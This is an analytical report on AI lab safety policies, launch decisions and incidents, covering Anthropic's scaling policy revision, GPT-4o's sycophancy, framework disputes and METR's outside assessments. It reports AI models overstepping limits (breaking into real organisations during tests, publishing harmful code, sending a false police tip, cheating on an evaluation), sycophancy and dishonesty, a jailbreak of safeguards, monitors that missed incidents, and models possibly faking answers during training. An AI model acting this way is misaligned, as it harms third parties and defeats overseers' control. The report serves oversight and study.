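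Many of the people involved had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made strong protection a company goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with different departments to keep the work on track. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved the same protection without something very much like the policy, though he isn't sure the result justified all the effort.

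Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, estimated in the comments on the post that about ten hours of work would defeat the safeguards on any model. Another commenter pointed out that his example concerned a chemical weapon, which the relevant safeguards didn't cover. A member of the team behind that example replied that the team had later bypassed the biological safeguards too, with roughly 40 person-hours of work, and that the weakness had since been fixed. The policy got a safeguard built that no department might otherwise have taken on, but it didn't make that safeguard very hard for a skilled team to defeat.

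Karnofsky concludes from these cases that a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable, as protection against jailbreaks was and protection against the most capable governments was not. Version 3.0 therefore includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to motivate people, and thinks they may get more done with a specific, realistic goal than with a frightening one nobody expects to meet.

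This is a good account of how to get safety work done inside a company, but it leaves open what the company should do if everything it can achieve still isn't enough. Under the old policy, the company would have stopped. Karnofsky thinks stopping could sometimes be right, but he has little confidence that anyone could define those circumstances well in advance. He also concedes that version 3.0 does not force any company to write a good risk report or set worthwhile goals. He is relying on committed staff and on outsiders who compare companies' reports.

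### The critics' case

Critics reply that a company hasn't really committed to something if it can revise the commitment as soon as it becomes inconvenient. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on. Some had seen the promise to pause as the compromise that made it acceptable for the company to keep building more powerful models.

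Much of the evidence concerns what Anthropic's staff told people. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them as tightly as Odysseus to his mast. He also quotes an old exchange in which someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read the policy.

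Hubinger now says that he was describing the limits the text set, not promising that they would stay the same. Habryka finds this unconvincing. He argues that someone who asks whether a website will share their private messages wants to know what the website will do, and would feel cheated if its owner quoted the privacy policy and then changed it the following week. Karnofsky objects that Anthropic couldn't change its policy at will, since he spent about a year getting the revision through. But that delay came from inside the company, and no outsider had the power to block the revision.

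The critics also expect labs to use their discretion in favour of release. There will nearly always be a competitor that seems less careful, and Mowshowitz fears that Anthropic will use this as an excuse to go ahead regardless of the danger. Research on motivated reasoning somewhat supports that fear. So does Karnofsky, who writes that he doesn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this.

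The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz agreed that announcing the change early was better than quietly breaking the rule just before a release. They object that Anthropic gained trust, staff and freedom from criticism by making a promise it was unlikely to keep, and they say people should now put less trust in its next one. Karnofsky thinks that treating every loosened commitment as a betrayal would make companies afraid to correct their mistakes.

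The critics have the stronger argument about what such a promise is worth to outsiders. A rule restrains the company that wrote it only to the extent that changing it is difficult or damaging, and in this case the change took a year of internal work and brought some bad publicity. But Karnofsky's point about distorted assessments is also strong, and making the rule harder to change would not address it. If a lab must stop whenever its own tests find a dangerous ability, a firmer rule gives it even more reason not to find one, so a rule with fixed consequences needs someone outside the lab to do the testing.

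Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, were at first rather negative about Anthropic's revision, because dropping the promise to pause makes it more likely that the company will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they worked on the analysis, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and partly because its new reports cover internal models and explain the company's reasons for going ahead.

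They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the reports. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the deployment of very capable models. These commitments would be fairly cheap and easy for an outsider to check. In their view, whether the revision does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how its competitors respond.

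### What Anthropic did under the new policy

Events in November 2026 provided an early test of Karnofsky's claim that softer consequences make honesty easier. In a November 10 securities filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In a system card dated the previous day, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the filing was about the company's research as a whole, not just that model.

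As Karnofsky predicted, Anthropic was willing to say that it had crossed a major threshold even before it was clear that its current models had done so. But the admission committed the company to much less than it might have under the old policy, when a similar finding could have required a halt. In version 3.0, the main commitment attached to this threshold was to pursue the relevant goals on the company's own Roadmap. Anthropic also had a legal reason to be candid, since a company selling shares can be sued for misleading investors. Nobody can tell how it would have judged the same evidence under the old rules.

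The pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported came on November 30. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also disclosed a delay in training. This counts against the prediction that discretion would always favour release. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a long and costly pause, but after only a few days it is too early to say whether this one will be long or costly.

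The pause also does not resolve the question of binding commitments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. He still considers halting AI development neither feasible nor desirable, and wants legislation that would set limits for the whole industry. Anthropic can decide for itself both when to pause and when to resume.

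### A separate document for California

Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53, and it is separate from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework was published on December 19, 2025, and covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a plan.

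Anthropic had supported the law, saying in its announcement that the law would ensure that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" (quoted in Wu (2025), *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). Two months later, Anthropic openly dropped its voluntary policy's promise to pause. The law did little to protect that promise, because it fines companies for violating their compliance frameworks and the promise was made elsewhere.

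The compliance framework is less detailed than the voluntary policy in at least one important area. In version 2.2 of the voluntary policy, Anthropic said it expected independent checks of its threat assessment, sample audits of whether its security controls worked, and regular attacks by well-known outside experts. Version 3.0 omitted this passage. The nearest equivalent in the compliance framework says that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Zhu classifies the passage as relocated, and found no mention of the move in Anthropic's account of version 3.0.

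The legally binding compliance framework, which the state would enforce, also tends to follow the voluntary policy. Anthropic revised the framework six days after it issued version 3.0 of the voluntary policy. In July it reworded the policy's threshold for automated research, and sixteen days later it changed the framework to match.

Keeping a separate voluntary policy lets a company set ambitious safety goals it might not meet. If missing those goals could bring a fine, its lawyers would have good reason to remove them. But separating the documents means that the law applies most directly to the one with fewer promises, while the public is likely to judge the company by the other. OpenAI also has a companion document, a Frontier Governance Framework published in May 2026.

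Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog, which is more than the law requires. But when Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from the site that hosted them, so nobody could compare the changelog with the texts it described. A general statement about a group of commitments is enough to meet California's duty to justify material changes, or the EU's duty to explain how and why a framework changed.

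The strict silent revision rate was 60% for the three revisions that companies completed before California's law took effect and 67% for the five that came later. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made any difference. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Europe's AI Office could already make such a list for companies that have signed the Code, because it receives each of their updates within five business days.

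A lab can publish a change to its safety framework without giving anyone the power to stop it. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard for its stronger security protections eight days before activating them. According to the company's version history, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered, and the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor and published a redline, but it didn't need approval from anyone outside the company.

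## Launch decisions and incidents at AI labs

Companies rarely publish their internal arguments over a release. In a few cases since 2025, though, a lab or its critics have disclosed enough to reconstruct much of what the procedure required, what staff knew, what the company decided and how it explained itself afterwards. Some of these cases concern launches, and others concern tests that were supposed to affect nobody outside the lab, in which a model did something its developer hadn't foreseen.

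### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release the next day, saw over the weekend that something was wrong, and began withdrawing the update on Monday, April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

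The review had four parts. Automated tests measured skills such as maths and coding, along with personality. Experienced staff talked to the model in informal sessions they called "vibe checks". Safety tests, which could block a launch, looked mostly for harm that malicious users might do. Finally, an A/B test gave a small number of users the new model and recorded how they liked it, including their thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates.

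None of the tests OpenAI used in launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but OpenAI hadn't made that work part of the launch review.

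OpenAI's automated results for the update looked good, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although nobody explicitly called it sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back based on those comments alone, but launched it because users had responded well. A week later, it described the decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI did ask whether the update was good enough to release, so this was not a clear case of checklist compliance replacing judgment. Its mistake was to give the A/B test too much weight. People often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model should do at least as well with users as a sound one. As a hypothetical example, suppose OpenAI initially sees a 5% chance that an update is too sycophantic. Testers feel uneasy about 40% of sycophantic updates and 10% of sound ones, so their unease raises that chance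 to about 17%. If 90% of sycophantic updates and 80% of sound ones pass the A/B test, a pass should make OpenAI slightly more worried, because it raises the chance to about 19%.

The A/B test wasn't independent of the training either. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new *reward signal*, a score that training pushes the model to increase, and then used the same kind of ratings to judge the result. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later it added that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone seemed to have weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy.

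OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch review. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the metrics looked good. Testers' unease now formally counts in the decision, but the promise doesn't settle how much unease is enough to block a launch. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they felt slightly uneasy about most updates, their warning was weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight.

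### Three disputes over what a rule required

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes three releases that she thinks broke or evaded the developer's own framework. This is a critic's account, since she draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for any model with that classification. In its safety report, OpenAI first said it was activating the associated safeguards, but much later in the report conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant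 the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Outside critics Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was clear.

Even if the text allows OpenAI's reading, it is a problem because the company also said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. If so, it had no reliable test to trigger the safeguards, and a model might need them for months before anyone could prove it. Morton Thiokol's engineers faced a similar burden of proof before the Challenger launch. OpenAI could reverse the burden by applying the safeguards until it can show that a model lacks this ability.

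Google faced a dispute over which model it had evaluated. On February 12, 2026, it released an updated version of Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult reasoning problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had also done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

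A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. The inference is reasonable but unproven. Part of the gap in scores could come from the mode itself, since models usually do better on such problems when they can reason for longer. But Google's first answer was weak whichever model produced the higher score, because the company's promise depended on how much performance had improved, and a score more than twice as high looks like a material increase.

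xAI's rule left the least room for interpretation. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding agents do.

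xAI's later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but also places it just below the limit, which only makes sense if it measures dishonesty.) The result recalls the leases that companies wrote for 74% of an asset's life to stay under a 75% limit. It could also be a coincidence. If the benchmark had a thousand questions, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, so a score of 49% couldn't establish that the true rate was under 50%. xAI has since dropped the numerical limit from its framework.

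Clearer drafting might have prevented the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, but xAI's limit was already clear, and the company decided which models it covered. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the OpenAI dispute before release. California's attorney general might now be able to take such a case to court if the disputed promise is in the framework a company uses to comply with state law, but the public would already have the model by then.

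### Caution that went beyond the rules

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger ASL-3 protections, although it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. It called the step precautionary and provisional. In *Claude 4 You*, Mowshowitz defended acting before the evidence was conclusive, arguing that Anthropic already needed the protections if it might need them soon.

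Calling the decision "precautionary" overstates how far it went beyond the rules. Anthropic's policy at the time required the company to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show that the model was under it. The measures also didn't stop the launch, and Anthropic expected them to make Claude refuse requests on only a very narrow set of topics. Still, the company could have argued that an unproven risk required no action, and it chose to accept the burden of the measures instead.

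Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the same release included, for the first time, a detailed alignment assessment. It covered many kinds of misalignment that tests against the weapons thresholds would not have revealed.

A later decision cost Anthropic more potential sales. In April 2026 it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive security work, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This restriction was voluntary, since none of the capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerned hacking. The pause in general releases that Anthropic announced in November 2026 was also voluntary.

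OpenAI has also stopped work voluntarily. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, OpenAI isolated an internal research model after a serious incident in July 2026 and put its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards. By then OpenAI's models had broken into another company, so it acted under heavy public pressure. These cases show that discretion can produce caution, but they can't show how often it does so before any harm has occurred.

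### Security tests that reached the real internet

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found a fourth case in August. The tests, all built by the same outside partner, were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

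In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a package of harmful code on PyPI, a public library that programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet around it as a simulation. Anthropic largely accepted this account in its July report and called the incidents closer to operational failures.

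In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but it carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed the same evidence, without the earlier context, to separate copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned with a bias towards continuing its task and had acted recklessly. It also admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model had written.

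This is one of the better examples of adaptive governance capacity at a lab. Anthropic had an interest in finding an operational failure, which mainly calls for better-isolated test machines, rather than misalignment, which means something is wrong with the model it sells. It still designed experiments that could refute the milder explanation and published the result within six weeks.

Anthropic writes that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Earlier system cards had described milder cases, in which Claude Fable 5 rationalised price-fixing in a business exercise and Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials. Anthropic therefore knew about this kind of behaviour but had underestimated how severe it could be. Its tests had never given a model a task with no permitted solution in an environment that showed mixed signs of being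 real.

Anthropic has now built such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to the real internet.

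Anthropic also changed its monitoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Another set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake. A lab that relied on such a monitor would have completed its check without catching the incident.

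### A false murder tip

In a different test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page about an unsolved murder had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

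A Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this among several cases that the company says had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic had banned anything destructive, along with logins, new accounts, purchases and entering personal data, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The ban on anything destructive could have covered submitting the tip, since false evidence can damage a murder inquiry, but the model evidently didn't apply it that way.

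| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 18 | The model submits the tip |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three break-ins during security tests |
| September 9 | Anthropic publishes the results of a search through 481 million transcripts for similar break-ins |
| September 28 | Anthropic finds the tip and ends the test |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026); its own report gives October 8 |
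| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report |

Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip, partly because it started its review of old transcripts with cybersecurity tests and left "lower-risk" ones until last, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Starting with the largest risks is sensible, and American auditors have done so since 2007, but it requires ranking the risks before reading the evidence. Tests that left a model free to act on randomly chosen live websites probably should have ranked higher.

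The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic said it told the police as soon as it finished its technical review. That explanation is only partly convincing, because the company knew enough to end the test on the day it found the tip. California's reporting law would have done little to speed up the report, since it probably doesn't cover an action that was done openly and injured nobody.

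Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Several of the other cases fit this description. When Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool on a university's website, it exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server. Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee.

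Persistence explains the murder tip less well, because no restriction was blocking the model. Anthropic wrote that the model appeared to be producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If so, a model needs to learn both to stop at obstacles and to recognise that a real person may read what it submits.

Anthropic may have had an earlier warning. Novaknown relays press reports that the company's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August. If someone had noticed the May application, Anthropic could have added submitting forms to its list of forbidden actions before the murder tip.

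Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also built tools that blocked every case in the report in testing. These tools are useful, but blocking known cases doesn't establish that they will catch the next kind. Cutting off internet access doesn't require anyone to predict which website a model will misuse. A simple, strict rule can therefore protect against some failures that nobody has imagined, provided it limits what the model can reach.

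### Which cases become public

Anthropic published its own account of the murder tip and the break-ins. In a similar incident during a security test in May 2026, Google's Gemini model guessed credentials to get into three real companies' websites. Bot Mutiny cites a report in The Verge that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Comparing labs by their public incidents would therefore make the more open ones look worse.

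Successful judgment is also hard to observe. If testers' doubts stop a bad update, the company may never mention it, and if managers overrule doubts that prove unfounded, nobody has a reason to write about it. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o describes one case where the testers were right. Estimating how often companies should act on such doubts would require records of all the updates that testers disliked, including those that went well.

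Even a detailed public report may leave out who knew what. Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic in August whether anyone at the company or at Irregular, a security firm, had seen unusual activity in the test environments before July 23. The later letter says that Anthropic's reply did not address the question. It also asks whether anyone had collected network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. The remedy depends on the answers. If an engineer noticed strange traffic and didn't report it, the problem resembles the structural secrecy at NASA, but if nobody had the job of reading the logs, Anthropic lacked a basic procedure it needed.

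A company can also fail to find its own incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of tests that had internet access. Anthropic found those tests only while preparing records for METR, an independent evaluator. It later searched 481 million transcripts, using an automated scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. Anthropic found no further incidents as severe as the four break-ins, but the search relied on one of its own models to recognise misbehaviour by others.

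### Rules tied to public release

A review before launch, like the one GPT-4o went through, is for deciding whether to release a model to the public. Anthropic regularly tests its models before release to help establish whether they are safe. Running those tests caused the break-ins, so a refusal to launch would have come too late to prevent them.

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for the test, and that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that models inside labs haven't necessarily gone through much safety testing. He thought this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, but didn't name one.

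Labs have a good reason to switch off some safeguards during internal tests. If a filter blocks hacking, a test of hacking ability will mostly measure the filter. Requiring every public safeguard in every test would therefore make the tests less informative. Isolating tests from the internet doesn't have this drawback, and Anthropic believes the four break-ins wouldn't have happened if its partner's test environments had been isolated as intended.

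Work by contractors also falls between testing and public use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the safeguards on platforms used by data-labelling contractors. In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Mythos Preview, was exposed for about two weeks without classifiers to block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. It reported that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data. Restricting the model's release had kept it from the public but hadn't ensured that everyone with access faced the same safeguards.

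Some rules do apply to models used inside the company, such as California's requirement that labs summarize the risks from internal use. These summaries help outsiders learn how a lab manages its models, but a report due every few months can't stop an agent that acts within minutes. To stop one, a lab needs limits on access and someone watching while the model runs.

A model may also reason about its own training. If it thinks one answer is correct but expects its trainers to reward another, it might give the answer they would reward so that training doesn't change its goals. It could do this whether its goals are good or bad. Reviewers examine only the finished model before launch, so a lab that wants to catch such reasoning has to look for it during training.

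## What outside assessors found inside AI labs

Most of what the public knows about launches and incidents at AI labs comes from the labs themselves. During 2026 Anthropic gave an outside group, METR, increasing access to the evidence behind its risk assessments. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but disagreed with how the company had described the pace of its research. It could publish only some of its reasons.

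### Checking the procedure and checking the conclusion

An assessor can check whether a lab followed its procedure or whether it reached the right conclusion. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, for example, concluded that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's progress. An assessor needs the policy, the dated report, the colleagues' written criticism and a record of the two executives' decision to check the procedure. She can check the conclusion only if she knows how capable the unreleased models are, how much computing power went into them and how many people the company hired in the meantime. She also needs enough expertise to analyse those figures independently and the freedom to publish a different answer.

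Procedural checks can still catch serious failures. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its contractor platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. An auditor who listed every route to the models and checked that the classifiers were on for each could have found this gap within days, without knowing any biology. Judging whether the classifiers were good enough to stop a determined user is harder, and that auditor could not have done it.

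### What METR was allowed to see

METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models and assesses the risks of building them. In its reviews of Anthropic's reports in early 2026, it mostly examined whether the written argument was sound. It read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic sent a revised version on March 3, and METR expected the public text to follow it.

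A second review covered Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. In a summary that May, METR (2026) again expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A reviewer who criticizes the reasoning in this way may well think that the risk was very low. The revisions are modest evidence that outside criticism can change what a lab writes.

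On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Outsiders would instead see the confidential material and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic thinks evaluators need expertise and independence, and that independence rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate.

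Five days later METR published a review written under older terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it. The table compares those terms with the terms of a check METR (2026) carried out before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, and of the high-access work it published in November.

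| | Mythos 5.1 check (September) | Misalignment review (October) | Acceleration assessment (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and a few tests of its own | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Eleven weeks of access to internal data, and about 15 interviews |
| Anthropic's control over the text | Could review and edit it | Could veto or redact it | Could redact non-public information |
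| What happened | METR signed off on the final text | No redactions, minor changes of wording | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A reviewer who has only the report can find a weak step in its argument but can't discover that the company left out an awkward test result. Anthropic never used its veto, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text. But a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may write more gently from the start, and nobody outside could tell.

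For the November work, METR kept the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from mid-August until late October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data about training, such as computing power and staffing, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but it largely had to trust that Anthropic's records were accurate.

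### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August Risk Report covered its models up to July 15. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and disclosed a stronger internal model, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment assessment, which may catch mistakes but is hardly an independent opinion. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the whole report but had not.

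METR disagreed with Anthropic most sharply about research speed. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an observed or expected doubling of its pace, compared with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it made before AI contributed much. METR calls this an early-warning threshold. Anthropic could reach it long before its models could replace its researchers, and the company still considers such replacement a distant prospect for its newest model.

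Anthropic wrote in the public version of the August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

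In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, and that the public report understated the acceleration. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

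The public sentence was true of Anthropic's best guess, but it was misleading because readers would naturally picture a speed-up of perhaps 1.3 or 1.5 and would not guess that the company itself considered two plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The policy attaches consequences to a speed-up of two, so "less than two" is enough to apply it. But for judging how fast the danger is growing, the difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters.

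The correction came in METR's review, published 83 days after the report. By then Anthropic had published the system card for a newer model, Mythos 5.1. A review that takes three months can do little about decisions the company has already made, though it can improve the next assessment.

### How fast Anthropic was speeding up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day, addressed the same question for October. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

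| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The benchmark figures use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. The figure is lower when other developers are included. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

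METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current increase, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, other factors alone would have raised it to only about 1.2 times the old rate. But METR called its estimate of AI's share substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff had not agreed on that share.

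Staff who voted in informal Slack polls said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, thinks the figure is consistent with a doubling of the overall rate of AI progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she notes that better models come from both more computing power and better algorithms. Suppose computing power contributes one unit of progress a year and algorithms contribute two. To double the total from three to six while computing power still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute five, 2.5 times as much as before.

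Researchers also need computing power to run experiments, so faster researchers don't produce proportionally faster discoveries. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour. Improving algorithms 2.5 times as fast would then take about 6 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly 10 times because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, though she says the true figure could be much higher or lower. Her calculation makes the poll look less implausible, but it depends heavily on the model's assumptions, and people who enjoy a tool tend to overrate it.

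Cotra also concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. METR's benchmark figure doesn't quite establish that, because the policy uses a different baseline. If Anthropic progressed faster during some period before AI began helping than it did on average between March 2024 and October 2025, doubling that average would not reach the threshold. The other evidence METR saw might help settle the question, but Anthropic redacted most of it.

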